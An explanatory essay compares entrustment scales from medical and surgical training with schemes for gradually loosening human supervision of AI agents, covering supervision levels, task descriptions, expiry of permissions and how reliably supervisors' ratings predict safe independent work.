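# Entrustment Scales from Medical and Professional Training as a Model for Promoting AI Agents

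## What does it mean to promote an AI agent, and why compare it with training a professional?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions with software tools as well as producing text. An organisation that uses one has to decide how closely people will check its work, and a common approach is to check closely at first and loosen the checks in steps. For example, a retailer's agent might start by reading a customer's message, looking up the order and drafting a refund, which an employee reviews and pays. After a few months, the agent makes the payment itself once an employee approves it. Later, it pays refunds without approval.

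Professions have long treated newcomers this way. A medical resident (a qualified doctor training in a specialty) starts under close supervision and then, task by task, works without it. Medical educators record this progression in entrustment scales, where each step is a level of supervision rather than a grade of quality. Several recent schemes for AI agents follow the same pattern, and Weber and Taneja (2026) named theirs after it in *The Digital Apprentice*.

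The refund agent resembles products already on sale. DeepL, the translation software company, describes an agent that logs in to a firm's billing system through a browser, checks the customer's subscription against the refund policy and, if configured to, pauses with a summary for a person to approve. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", but it gives no way to measure that confidence and no threshold for it.

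### Configurations, promotions and the timing of review

A system that can call the payment software is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only explains the refund policy is not. OpenAI breaks an agent into a model, tools and instructions. Data sources and stored memory also shape what a deployed agent does, and together these parts make up its configuration. If the retailer swaps the model or rewrites the policy document, the configuration is different, even if the retailer still calls it "the refund agent". Sometimes the retailer does not choose the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agent products, reports that HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, selects the model automatically.

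Promoting an agent means moving it to a level with less human supervision for a named task, and demoting it means moving it to a level with more. Removing an approval step is the obvious kind of promotion, but raising a limit can also be one. Under the rule in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a change has to meet the requirements for promotion if it allows even one consequential request that the old limits would have stopped. For example, a retailer that raises the largest refund its agent can pay without approval from $50 to $200 has promoted the agent for refunds between those amounts.

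Demotion is usually quicker than promotion. Weber and Taneja require evidence on the particular skill and a recorded human authorisation before an agent moves up, but their system moves it down automatically when quality degrades. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for agents that write software, has the same asymmetry and gives the example of a model upgrade that pushes a monitored error measure past its limit. This seems right for refunds too, because leaving an agent at too high a level can mean paying out money wrongly, whereas leaving it at too low a level takes some clerical time.

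What changes at each step is mostly when a person looks:

- In prior review, a person checks each action before it takes effect.
- In after-the-fact review, a person checks each action after it has taken effect.
- In sampled review, a person checks only a share of actions after they have taken effect.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a scheme for computer-network operations that covers much of this range. The agent first suggests repairs for a person to carry out, then carries them out after approval, then acts and is reviewed afterwards, and finally, in approved categories, acts without people. *Soei* introduces sampling at a level where agents build on one another's work.

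The differences between these kinds of review matter more than their similar names suggest. Prior review can stop a wrong refund. After-the-fact review can only find it, which is tolerable if the retailer can get the money back but much less so if it can't. Sampled review misses most errors by design. Suppose the agent pays 2,000 refunds a month and one in a hundred is wrong. A reviewer who checks a random 5% will see, on average, one of the twenty wrong refunds, and in a little over a third of months she will see none. Over a long period, the retailer can still use the sample to estimate the error rate, but it protects very few customers.

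### Capability, autonomy and trust

Capability is how well the agent can do a task, measured for example by the share of refund requests it would settle correctly if nobody stepped in. Autonomy is what people let it do without them. Trust, which links the two, is someone's judgement from the evidence so far that the agent will do a particular task well enough with a given amount of checking. Entrustment is acting on that judgement by handing over the task. People often confuse these terms, and some published scales encourage the confusion. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and measures, notes that researchers grade autonomy by how well the agent performs tasks, by the agent's role towards the user, or by the user's role towards the agent. If a scale grades autonomy by performance, a better agent is more autonomous by definition, even if a person still approves its every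 step.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade an agent's autonomy by the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they argue that it is a design decision developers can make separately from capability. To make this argument, they vary only the user's role. The agent always has the same model, which can work a computer's graphical interface, and the same tools for browsing, running code and writing documents. It shares a computer with its user, who always asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

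| Level | User's role | With the research request | Carried over to refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request | The employee settles each case; the agent looks up orders and suggests wording |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent agree a plan, split the work and run in parallel; the user can take over at any time | The employee takes the awkward cases and can take back any of the others |
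| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work and asks for direction; the user comments but may have no way to take over | The agent works each case and asks the employee how to treat unusual ones |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle, such as a login, or needs sign-off on a consequential action | The agent works alone and stops for sign-off above a set sum |
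| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report; the user can read the logs and has an emergency off-switch | The agent pays every refund; the employee can read the log or shut it down |

Feng and colleagues only sketched these five versions; nobody built them or compared their reports. A sketch is enough for their argument. If the same agent could run at any of the five levels, its capability doesn't determine the level, so somebody must choose it. They add that a less capable agent can run alone on a simple, well-bounded task. The argument isn't meant to tell the retailer which level to choose.

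The refund agent's level in its middle stage, when an employee approves every payment, depends on whether the task is the payment alone or the whole exchange with the customer. That stage sounds like level 4, but Feng and colleagues' example of a capable agent with low autonomy is one that has to consult its user before each action. This ambiguity is one reason to attach every promotion to a named task. The roles also do not distinguish reviewing every action afterward from reviewing a sample, since observer is the nearest role for both.

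Their proposal for measuring autonomy partly undoes the separation. In what they call an assisted evaluation, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a user then gets more and more involved until the results pass a threshold. The least involvement needed to pass determines the agent's level. This measures how much help the agent needs, which is much closer to capability than to a developer's choice. An agent that needs no help would come out at level 5 even if its developer meant it to ask permission for everything. I would keep the definition and use the test only to measure how much help an agent needs.

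A company can also give an agent less autonomy than it could handle. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) report two such cases from ExxonMobil, where they work, in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They rate each agent on two five-step scales, one for capability and one for allowed autonomy. One agent finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It was rated able to do this unsupervised, but a person still approves the consequential repairs because refilling missing data badly can corrupt the systems that depend on it. The other agent helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It was rated able to act under supervision, but the company only lets it advise, because there is no independent record to check its conclusions against and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. These cases show that a company does separate capability from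 permission, but because its own staff made the ratings, they leave open whether the levels were right.

Unlike Feng's group, Zheng and colleagues let capability set a ceiling on autonomy, so an agent at the third level of capability can have at most the third level of autonomy. The disagreement shrinks if capability means capability at a specific task, since an agent with modest general ability may be good enough at refunding late parcels. More importantly for promotion, they remark that an organisation might move the sensor-data agent from advising to acting, without reassessing its capability, as the organisation gets better at reversing mistakes and more confident in the agent. The agent would be no more capable than before, but its mistakes would do less damage and people would know it better.

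Trust can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed usage records from Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Some users may simply have changed a default they disliked, as Anthropic acknowledges, and those who reach 750 sessions are probably not representative of everyone who started.

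Another reason approvals are poor evidence of trust is that, as Weber and Taneja point out, a low rate of corrections can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. An employee who approves 400 refunds in a row leaves the same record either way.

### Why the trainee is the natural comparison

A senior doctor with a new resident is in much the same position as the retailer. Examinations measure what the resident knows but miss much of the job. Tests of AI agents have a similar gap. Anthropic observes that a leading measure of how long a task models can complete comes from an idealised setting, with no human interaction and no real-world consequences, and Feng and colleagues add that benchmark scores do not show how an agent will deal with its user. So in both cases somebody has to watch real work, in amounts small enough that they can still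 correct mistakes.

The supervisor also has to judge the agent from outside. Staufer and colleagues write that a business deploying an agent on a platform such as HubSpot's "cannot inspect underlying model behavior". Developers publish little to make up for this. Of the 30 products surveyed, 25 disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 the survey found no information on third-party testing. Ten products show detailed traces of the agent's actions and reasoning. A trace helps the supervisor judge the case it records, much as a resident's notes do, but she still has to infer how the agent will handle the next case.

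The supervisor also has to decide before she can be sure, because she can only learn how a trainee or an agent works unsupervised by letting them do so. By then the patient has had the treatment or the customer has the money. Schemes for handing over authority deal with this uncertainty by making the first steps small and letting the supervisor take authority back.

Many scales for AI borrow from the levels of driving automation, but Zheng and colleagues object that such analogies often combine technical ability and permission in a single progression. Workplaces routinely separate the two. Someone may be fully able to do a task and still need approval for it, or have authority only within a narrow scope. Promoting an AI agent requires the same distinction, and training schemes have applied it for decades to one person and one task at a time.

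A resident, however, learns from the senior doctor's corrections, and that improvement is part of the reason for giving her more independence. Weber and Taneja call their agent a "developmental learner", but in the first phase of their design the system only stores people's corrections and retrieves them to steer later outputs, while the underlying model stays the same. Many agents may not even do this. A supplier can also replace an agent's model overnight, and nothing comparable happens to a resident. Which parts of the human schemes depend on the newcomer being a person who learns, and which would work for anything that people have to judge from the outside?

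## How does an entrustment scale work in medical training?

Supervising doctors decide every day whether they can leave a trainee alone with a patient, but many assessment forms instead have them grade the trainee, from "unsatisfactory" to "superior", on broad competencies such as medical knowledge, communication or professionalism. *The do’s, don’ts and don’t knows of direct observation of clinical skills* objects that supervisors giving such grades aren't told whether to compare the trainee with other trainees or with a fixed standard. The grades also leave open whether a resident who scores 4 out of 5 for communication and 3 for medical knowledge can admit tonight's patients by herself.

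Olle ten Cate, a professor of medical education in Utrecht, noted in *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016) that competency marks often do not translate into a judgement that the trainee can work unsupervised. He had proposed a remedy in a short 2005 paper, where, as he recalls in *When I say … entrustability* (2019), he coined the word "entrustability" to describe activities that supervisors can sensibly decide to hand over. The supervisor picks a piece of work and asks how much supervision this trainee needs to do it, instead of grading the person. An entrustable professional activity (EPA) is a unit of work, such as admitting a patient, that a supervisor can hand to a trainee who has shown competence.

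The difference between an EPA and a competency still confuses educators. Ten Cate and Taylor (2020), in *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*, explain it with gallbladder removal. "Performing cholecystectomies" is an EPA because it could be an item in a surgeon's job description. The competencies are what the surgeon brings to it, such as manual skill, good decisions and the ability to discuss with a patient whether surgery is needed. They add that an EPA must be a real contribution to care, something that "does not have to be checked again". A student nurse who takes a patient's temperature and records it without a double check has performed a very small EPA. If a supervisor always reviews a medical student's list of possible diagnoses before anyone acts on it, making the list is a good exercise but not an EPA.

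### The five levels

The scale that ten Cate attached to EPAs has five levels, and each is a permission.

| Level | What the trainee may do | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Be present and watch | Does the task |
| 2 | Do the task | Stays in the room and steps in unprompted |
| 3 | Do the task | Stays outside the room but can come quickly if needed |
| 4 | Do the task unsupervised | Supervises only from a distance |
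| 5 | Supervise more junior trainees | Leaves the teaching of this task to the trainee |

The trainee starts doing the work at level 2, with the supervisor close enough to stop a mistake as it happens. At level 3, the supervisor no longer watches directly and comes only when somebody calls, so the patient's safety depends partly on the trainee noticing that something is wrong. At level 4, nobody is standing by for the case, and at level 5, the trainee decides how closely to supervise someone else.

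Ten Cate insists that the levels are separate decisions, not points on a continuous measure. He compares them with learning to drive, where a pupil is ready to drive with an instructor or without one, and there is no "2.4" in between. Moving the instructor to the back seat, where she can talk but not take the wheel, would add another distinct arrangement. Some programmes do add such steps. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance* describes a scale for medical students with a step at which the student works without the supervisor in the room, but the supervisor double-checks all the findings. This is close to reviewing an AI agent's work before it takes effect. The standard five levels have no close equivalent to such review, because a doctor in the room watches the work itself, whereas an employee who approves an agent's refund usually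 sees only the result.

Each entrustment level applies to one trainee on one task. Ten Cate and Taylor show the record of a "trainee Jones" on four tasks over four years. By the end of year two, Jones does two of the tasks unsupervised but still needs a supervisor in the room for the other two. By the end of year four, Jones supervises others on three tasks and does the fourth unsupervised. A single grade for year two would not show which tasks Jones could do without help, which is what a ward manager most needs to know.

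### What a full description of a task contains

An activity's title isn't enough to define what a trainee may do, so ten Cate and Taylor recommend an eight-part description. The table gives an example for gallbladder removal. The phases of care, the competency domains and the two surgical skills come from *Frequently Asked Questions about EPAs* (2024) by the American Board of Surgery, which certifies surgeons in the United States. The other entries are illustrative, and a hospital would write its own.

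| Part | What it settles | Gallbladder removal |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Which work the decision covers | Performing cholecystectomies |
| Specification and limitations | What is included and what is not | Care before, during and after the operation; not patients with suspected cancer |
| Risks in case of failure | What can happen to the patient | Injury to the bile duct, bleeding, infection, a second operation |
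| Competency domains | Which general abilities matter most | Patient care, medical knowledge, communication |
| Knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience | What the trainee must show first | Exposes the anatomy well enough to cut safely; recognises when to depart from the plan |
| Information sources | What evidence the decision rests on | Ratings by several surgeons who watched; a discussion of risks; a review of operation notes |
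| Expected level at each stage | When supervision should loosen | Supervisor outside the room from the fourth year; unsupervised by the end of the fifth |
| Expiry | When the permission lapses without practice | Two years without performing the operation |

Ten Cate and Taylor prefer to title an activity "Assessing patients using echocardiography" rather than "Assess a patient using echocardiography", because a formal entrustment decision covers future patients as well as the current one. They also object to titles that offer a choice, such as "give or receive a patient handover", since a trainee might have mastered only one of the two.

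The limitations define where the permission stops. For example, a resident in obstetrics may be allowed to handle complex deliveries unsupervised at a general hospital and then move to a referral centre that sees only the most complex cases. Ten Cate and Taylor would put her back under direct or indirect supervision for a time, although her skills have not changed. They want permissions to carry over between comparable hospitals but consider a period of adjustment normal for any complex task.

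Ten Cate and Taylor added the section on risks to an earlier version of the framework because assessors facing a difficult decision tend to focus on the trainee and forget future patients. When the evidence for holding back a struggling trainee is thin, they promote by default. A written list of harms is meant to counter this. The example list for cataract care includes complications before, during and after surgery, as well as patients' anxiety and unnecessary cost. The supervisor can also use the list to structure a conversation with the trainee before loosening supervision. The supervisor asks whether the trainee knows what to do, has the background knowledge, is aware of the risks, and can say how to handle an unusual patient. Ten Cate and Taylor think even one simple question, "what will you do when you don't know what to do?", is informative.

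The information sources specify how many observations are needed as well as their type. The medical school in Utrecht requires two recent satisfactory conversations of this kind and two recent satisfactory brief observations for most of the smaller tasks within an EPA. Ten Cate and Taylor decline to set one number for every task. They report several cases in which programmes simply calculated competence from the count, which harmed both learning and entrustment decisions. They see the numbers as guidelines for experts, who still have to decide.

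Entrustment expires because skills fade without practice. In a survey that Ten Cate and Taylor cite, surgical programme directors perceive a marked loss of skill in residents who return from research fellowships of one to three years. Some tasks need practice every week or month, while for others a gap of several years does little harm, so each EPA needs its own expiry period. Ten Cate and Taylor compare the training institution to a car dealer who guarantees a new car for a certain number of years or miles. After the period lapses, the doctor can give up the task or work under supervision until trust is re-established. The institution cannot enforce either choice once the doctor has left, so for graduates the expiry date is only a signal unless a regulator or employer acts on it.

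### Help given and supervision recommended

After watching a resident operate, a surgeon could record either how much help she gave the resident or how much supervision the resident should have next time. Both are expressed as levels on a supervision scale, and people often confuse them.

Two well-known scales from surgery record how much help the supervisor gave the trainee. On the Zwisch scale, the surgeon ticks "show and tell", "active help", "passive help" or "supervision only". The Ottawa Surgical Competency Operating Room Evaluation (O-SCORE) has five steps, from "I had to do" to "I did not need to be there". *"Languaging" tacit judgment in formal postgraduate assessment* (van Enk and ten Cate, 2020) calls these scales retrospective and ten Cate's five levels prospective. A retrospective rating is easier to give because it reports what the supervisor did, but it can mislead about the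 trainee. Van Enk and ten Cate note that "I had to do" may mean that the operating room was running late, and "I did not need to be there" may be hindsight after a quiet night shift.

The O-SCORE spread under the name "entrustability scale". In *Reframing the O-SCORE as a Retrospective Supervision Scale Using Validity Theory*, Tavares and colleagues (2022) blame that name for some of the confusion that followed. They argue that a rating records one supervisor's experience of one encounter and is not a prediction of how the trainee will perform later. They want to drop "entrustment" from the name.

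The Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada put the O-SCORE, an entrustment scale, on its national observation forms. *Design and Implementation of a National Program of Assessment Model* reports that supervisors unexpectedly read a single form as a high-stakes judgment of whether the trainee could do the task alone in future. The College had reserved that judgment for a committee that reviews many forms.

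Wording can cause the same problem within a single form. The Australian and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists asks what level of supervision the trainee requires for "THIS case overall". *Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment* compared supervisors' ratings with trainees' own and found that some disagreements arose because supervisors allowed for complications that never occurred. The question is ambiguous, so supervisors may have been thinking of the next case while trainees rated the one they had just finished. Another possible reason is that the trainees did not know which complications to worry about.

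The American Board of Surgery combines the two approaches. Its scale has four levels: limited participation, direct supervision, indirect supervision and practice ready. The descriptions borrow language from the Zwisch scale. At direct supervision, for example, the surgeon "gives active help". But the Board defines the rating as the trust the supervisor would grant next time, based on what she has just seen. A surgeon who took over an unusually hard operation could therefore still rate the resident ready for indirect supervision in ordinary ones. This kind of rating is more useful for deciding a promotion, but it includes a prediction that only the resident's later work can test.

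### On-the-spot and formal decisions

Most entrustment decisions are made on the spot. For example, a supervisor tells a resident to admit a patient and says that, if the patient is stable, they can go over the case in the morning. She considers the resident, the patient and how busy the ward is. Her decision sets no precedent, so she or a colleague may stay in the room the next day. A formal decision, which the medical literature calls "summative", applies from then on. Because it gives up oversight of unknown future cases, ten Cate and Taylor say it should rest on evidence from several sources. They also note that formal decisions usually concern only the moves to indirect supervision, to unsupervised work and to supervising others.

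Van Enk and ten Cate describe how a Dutch paediatrics training programme makes entrustment decisions. Every supervisor completes an electronic form before the committee meets. The committee then discusses where the forms agree and differ, without the resident present, and must reach consensus. Users of the process told researchers that its structure made decisions robust. But other departments and hospitals do not always recognise the permissions, and possible legal challenges remain a concern.

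One dispute is about what such a committee may consider. Regulators including the Canadian Royal College bar committees from using impressions that nobody documented beforehand, to keep out hearsay and unfair bias. Van Enk and ten Cate point out a drawback: supervisors often know more about a trainee than they can put on a form, and they may not want to record some of it, such as trouble at home behind a poor week. A committee that sees only ticks on a form has to assume that they are enough to judge the trainee. Van Enk and ten Cate do not resolve the conflict, and it is hard to see how a general rule could reconcile a trainee's fair claim to see the reasons for being denied promotion with a patient's equally fair claim to a committee that listens to a colleague's doubts.

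According to van Enk and ten Cate, formal assessment in North America used only on-the-spot entrustment in 2020. The American Board of Surgery has since moved towards committee decisions. Its worksheet for clinical competency committees, the groups of teachers who review residents' progress, covers six months at a time. For each phase of an EPA, the committee picks one entrustment level and records how many short ratings informed it and how many supervisors gave them. It then picks a level for the whole EPA, using any other information it has.

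If a resident beyond the first year has had no ratings on a phase in the past six months, the American Board of Surgery tells the committee to carry over the previous level on the worksheet and enter zero for the number of ratings. The level can therefore remain in place without recent evidence, and it has no expiry date. The zero makes this visible, and six months is a short gap for many surgical skills, but ten Cate and Taylor recommend that permission expire after a set time without practice.

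### What supervisors weigh

In *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education*, Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues (2024) group the influences on an entrustment decision into the trainee, the task, the context, the supervisor and the relationship between supervisor and trainee. So the same resident may get more independence on one day than on another. The risk is higher with a complicated or acutely ill patient, or on a night when help is far away or the ward is full. Some supervisors tolerate more risk than others. The relationship also matters, because a supervisor who has worked with a resident for months can rely on evidence, whereas on the first day she has only his credentials and a first impression.

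Only some of these influences are facts about the trainee. A busy ward is a good reason not to leave a resident alone that night, but a nervous supervisor's rating from that night is partly noise if a committee uses it to judge the resident's ability.

For the trainee's part, ten Cate and Chen (2020), in *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision*, drew five qualities from studies of how supervisors decide:

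- Capability is the ability to do the specific task in a variety of contexts and in reasonable time, with a view of the whole clinical situation.
- Reliability is consistent, predictable and conscientious behaviour.
- Integrity is truthfulness and putting the patient's interests first.
- Humility is knowing one's limits, asking for help and learning from mistakes.
- Agency is a proactive attitude, including acting on a need that falls outside one's strict duties.

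Ten Cate's 2016 list had the first four, in slightly different words, and agency came later. Capability is the only one of the five that an ordinary skills test measures well. Gin and colleagues explain why supervisors need to know more than a trainee's capability by distinguishing trust from a bet. An investor who expects a company's share price to rise can buy shares even if she distrusts the company. A supervisor who trusts a trainee also believes that the trainee means well by the patient. This distinction correctly describes what the word "trust" means, but it is less clear how much it matters for safety. If a careless resident and a devoted one made the same mistakes and called for help at the same moments, their patients would fare the same. Good intentions matter mostly because they help a supervisor predict what the resident will do when nobody is watching.

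### Asking for help

Humility has a special place among the five qualities because a supervisor who has left the room can step in only if she knows that she should. Gin and colleagues therefore place part of the responsibility on the trainee, who has to recognise his limits and call her. They regard this as the main difference between trusting a trainee and trusting people in general, since most people who rely on someone have no expert available to step in.

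Suppose one resident handles 95 of 100 patients correctly but does not realize he needs help with the other five. A second resident handles only 90 correctly but calls for help with nine of the other ten. If the supervisor correctly handles every case she is called about, five of the first resident's patients get the wrong care, compared with one of the second's. The second resident is less skilled but safer at level 3. However, the supervisor has to take at least nine calls from him, and a resident who called about every patient would be safe but of no use.

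When the supervisor is in the room, she sees and corrects every mistake by either resident, so both sets of patients are safe and the first resident looks better. Level 2 therefore gives her good evidence of a trainee's skill but much weaker evidence of whether he will call for help, because he never has to. This is one reason to question him about unusual cases before moving him to level 3. Knowing when to call depends partly on recognising an unusual case, and the American Board of Surgery includes this in its level descriptions. A resident at indirect supervision can do straightforward operations but "will not recognize more complex variations", while one who is practice ready at gallbladder surgery recognises when to depart from the original plan.

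Whether a trainee calls for help also depends on the supervisor. Gin and colleagues write that the trainee takes a risk too, because he has to trust that the supervisor will support him and has judged his abilities properly. A resident who expects scorn for calling at three in the morning will probably call less often.

### Adoption in medical schools and surgery

In a quick search, ten Cate and Taylor found more than 450 journal articles published between 2007 and May 2020 with "entrustable" in the title or abstract. Interest had also spread to nursing, physiotherapy, dentistry, pharmacy and veterinary medicine, though they noted that practical use was growing more slowly than the number of proposals.

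In 2014, the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) published 13 core EPAs that it expects every medical graduate to perform without direct supervision on starting residency. *Piloting the Core Entrustable Professional Activities for Entering Residency*, by Brown, Hyderi and Warren, lists them. Most concern the individual patient: taking a history and examining the patient, ranking possible diagnoses, recommending and interpreting common tests, entering orders and prescriptions, documenting the encounter, presenting it orally, recognising urgent cases, obtaining consent and performing general procedures. The others are finding evidence to answer clinical questions, handing over patients, working in a team and identifying failures in the system.

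Some of these fit the concept badly. Ten Cate and Taylor, for example, call ranking possible diagnoses a mere exercise when a supervisor always reviews the ranking before anyone acts on it. The ten schools that piloted the list also had practical problems. Brown and colleagues describe large classes, many clinical sites and changing supervisors, which leave students with few lasting relationships in which trust could grow. Rules on safety, privacy and billing further limit what students may do for patients.

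Surgery has gone further. For years, the field inferred residents' readiness from stand-ins such as operation counts, test results and programme directors' statements, according to the American Board of Surgery's *Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)*. The Board tried five EPAs at 28 residency programmes from 2018 to 2020 and introduced 18 for general surgery nationally in July 2023. Vascular, paediatric and cancer surgery followed in August 2025 and surgical critical care in September 2025, according to the Board. After watching a resident work, a supervisor rates one phase of care on a phone app, which takes a minute or two.

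The Board counted about 290,000 completed assessments in general surgery by the end of May 2025. By October the total was over 525,000, according to an update from SAGES (2025), a society of gastrointestinal surgeons. If both figures counted the same thing, the monthly rate would have nearly quadrupled within half a year, so the second figure may well include ratings that the first did not, such as residents' ratings of themselves.

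Residents still receive far fewer ratings, on average, than the Board suggests. *The Path to Independence* (Diaconescu, Kasmirski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 186,242 ratings from July 2023 to July 2025, covering 9,966 residents at 344 programmes. That is about 19 ratings per resident over two years, whereas the Board's suggested minimum of two a week would produce about 100 a year. Some residents were in training for only part of the period, but that cannot explain most of the gap.

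So far, the ratings do not determine who becomes a surgeon. Residents who apply for the American Board of Surgery's qualifying exam in 2028 will have to submit the levels their committee assigned them and the number of ratings they received, according to the Board's *EPAs for General Surgery*. From 2029 they will need at least one rating in every phase of every EPA. The Board plans to start setting standards in February 2027 and will use the results to determine what numbers and levels it might require from 2030.

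Diaconescu and colleagues offer a first idea of what those standards could be. They averaged each resident's ratings for the operating phase of each EPA and looked for the training year when more than half of residents averaged indirect supervision or better. That was the second year for soft tissue infections, the third for appendicitis (65.3% of residents) and gallbladder disease (52.5%), and the fourth for colon disease (81.6%). The researchers suggest that programmes use such patterns to spot early which residents need support.

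These figures describe when surgeons say they would loosen supervision, which is useful for planning a residency but doesn't show that the residents would be safe. Residents are also supposed to request their own ratings, and some may ask after operations that went well. Averaging the ratings is also a problem, because it treats the scale as continuous, and ten Cate says it isn't. A resident rated 2, 2, 4 and 4 averages 3, or indirect supervision, although no surgeon who watched her chose that level. A committee that looked at the four cases could tell whether she is ready to work alone on simple cases but still needs someone beside her for harder ones.

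## How well do supervisors' entrustment judgements predict safe independent work?

A supervisor who rates a resident ready to work alone is predicting that the resident will treat future patients safely. If such predictions are good, supervisors who watch the same work should mostly agree, and the residents they call ready should later treat patients safely. Researchers have measured agreement many times and found that single ratings agree poorly. Fewer studies follow trainees into practice, and the main ones used a related kind of rating instead of an entrustment scale.

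*Entrustability Scales Outlining Their Usefulness for Competency Based Clinical Assessment* (2016) argues that supervisors give more reliable scores on forms built around decisions they already make than on forms built on abstract scales.

### Agreement between supervisors

Gates, Krumm and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Single-Question Workplace-Based Assessments in Surgery?*, recorded residents and their teachers during six operations. Nine faculty members then watched all six recordings and rated each resident on four scales, including ten Cate's five levels and the Zwisch scale. Because they all saw the same work, any difference in the scores for one recording came from the raters. The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the residents' performances, with 1 meaning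 perfect agreement. The four scales scored between 0.33 and 0.47, so more than half of the variation came from the raters, and the entrustment scale did not stand out from the rest.

This is only a rough estimate, because six recordings are a small sample and a video leaves out much of what a surgeon in the room knows, such as how the resident prepared. By the standard formula for averaging scores, a programme would need three to five raters of this quality to reach 0.7, a common minimum for a dependable score. Because this error comes from the raters, it would probably also affect employees who rate an AI agent's work.

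Several raters of one operation still can't show how the next one will go. *Direct observation of procedural skills (DOPS) assessment in diagnostic gastroscopy*, a nationwide study of trainees learning to examine the stomach with a camera, splits the variation in their scores into parts. Differences in ability accounted for 31%. Another 8% arose because some assessors were stricter than others, and 18% came from assessors' subjective views of the trainees. The largest part, 43%, was variation from case to case. If *m* assessors each watch *n* cases, these shares give the reliability of the trainee's average score:

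reliability = 31 / (31 + 26/*m* + 43/(*m* × *n*))

The 26 is the sum of the two parts that come from assessors. Adding cases with the same assessor shrinks only the last error term, while adding assessors shrinks both. A single rating has a reliability of 0.31. Nine ratings by one assessor reach 0.50, three from each of three assessors reach 0.70, and one from each of nine assessors would reach 0.80. Twenty ratings from each of two assessors fall just short of 0.70. Only 119 trainees (12.1%) had enough ratings from enough assessors to pass 0.70.

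Other researchers have made the same kind of estimate for different trainees. *Making robust assessments of specialist trainees' workplace performance* (Weller, Castanelli and colleagues, 2017) uses 7,808 compulsory ratings collected over one year from anaesthesia training in Australia and New Zealand. *There is no “too small” for frequent workplace-based assessment* covers anaesthesia residents whose supervisors rated them through a phone app. *Implementation of Core Entrustable Professional Activities in the Internal Medicine Clerkship* (Lister, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) covers 398 medical students in Minnesota and cites a much larger analysis of ratings from seven institutions.

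| Trainees | Ratings needed | Reliability reached | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gastroscopy trainees | 9, three from each of three assessors | 0.70 | *Direct observation of procedural skills (DOPS) assessment in diagnostic gastroscopy* |
| Anaesthesia trainees | 9, after adjustment for the trainee's stage | Above 0.8 | Weller and colleagues |
| Anaesthesia residents | 12, on three tasks by four supervisors | Above 0.7 | *There is no “too small” for frequent workplace-based assessment* |
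| Medical students at one school | 5, by five raters | 0.80 | Lister and colleagues |
| Medical students at seven institutions | From 3 to more than 560, with a median of 60 | 0.7 | Analysis cited by Lister and colleagues |

The gap between the last two rows is hard to explain. Lister and colleagues credit their low number to specially trained faculty, a simplified scale and years of practice with the method. But the seven-institution analysis of 53,565 ratings found that neither designated assessors nor a different scale consistently improved reliability. In 59 of its 77 calculations, differences between students explained less than a tenth of the variation in scores. This may be partly because students at the same stage resemble one another. When there is little real difference to detect, reliability will be low even if every rater is careful.

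The Minnesota estimate also comes from only 72 students and a single task, taking a history and examining the patient. Five ratings on each of the 13 core tasks would mean 65 per student in an eight-week placement, but students averaged 25. Lister and colleagues advise each school to calculate its own figure.

A bigger limitation for promotion is that a high coefficient means only that another set of raters would separate the trainees in much the same way. All of the raters could still be too generous. Weller and colleagues got their best result after adjusting each score for the supervision that a trainee at that stage would normally need for the case. Their adjusted score is good at finding trainees who are behind schedule (3% averaged below the expected standard), but a trainee can be on schedule and still be unsafe alone.

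Agreement among raters in one setting also may not carry over to another. *The Reliability of Rater Variability* (2020), a commentary, discusses a study of residents in simulated emergencies. The simulation raters agreed well with one another, and the supervisors who rated the same residents' clinical work agreed fairly well, but the two sets of ratings did not correlate. Perhaps simulations and clinical work require different skills, or perhaps one group was consistently rating something other than readiness.

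### Readiness at the end of training

If residents become ready for independence during training, ratings in the final year should show it. *Are Graduating Surgical Residents Ready for Practice?* (Lazar, Lin and Johnson, 2026) cites a large 2017 study which concluded that not all US general surgery residents are ready to perform core operations alone when they finish training. In that study, 444 surgeons at 14 programmes rated 536 residents immediately after 10,130 operations. The surgeons rated how well the resident had performed and used the Zwisch scale to rate how much help the resident had received.

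On core operations, the share of performances rated practice-ready or better rose from 12.3% in the first year to 77.1% in the last. In a statistical model, a typical resident in the final week of training had a 90.5% chance of a competent rating for an average core operation on an average patient. The chance was 84.6% if the patient was more complex and below 80% for the harder core operations.

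Surgeons gave residents independence much less often than they judged them ready for it. For five common operations, including gallbladder and appendix removal, only a third of the 357 Zwisch ratings in the last six months of training were "supervision only". This isn't directly comparable with the 77.1%, which covers all core operations over a full year. But Lazar and colleagues describe the same pattern in a more recent study of cancer surgery. Residents and fellows who performed at a practice-ready level or better were given the lowest level of supervision in under a quarter of cases. One reason Lazar and colleagues give is legal limits on how much a teaching surgeon may delegate.

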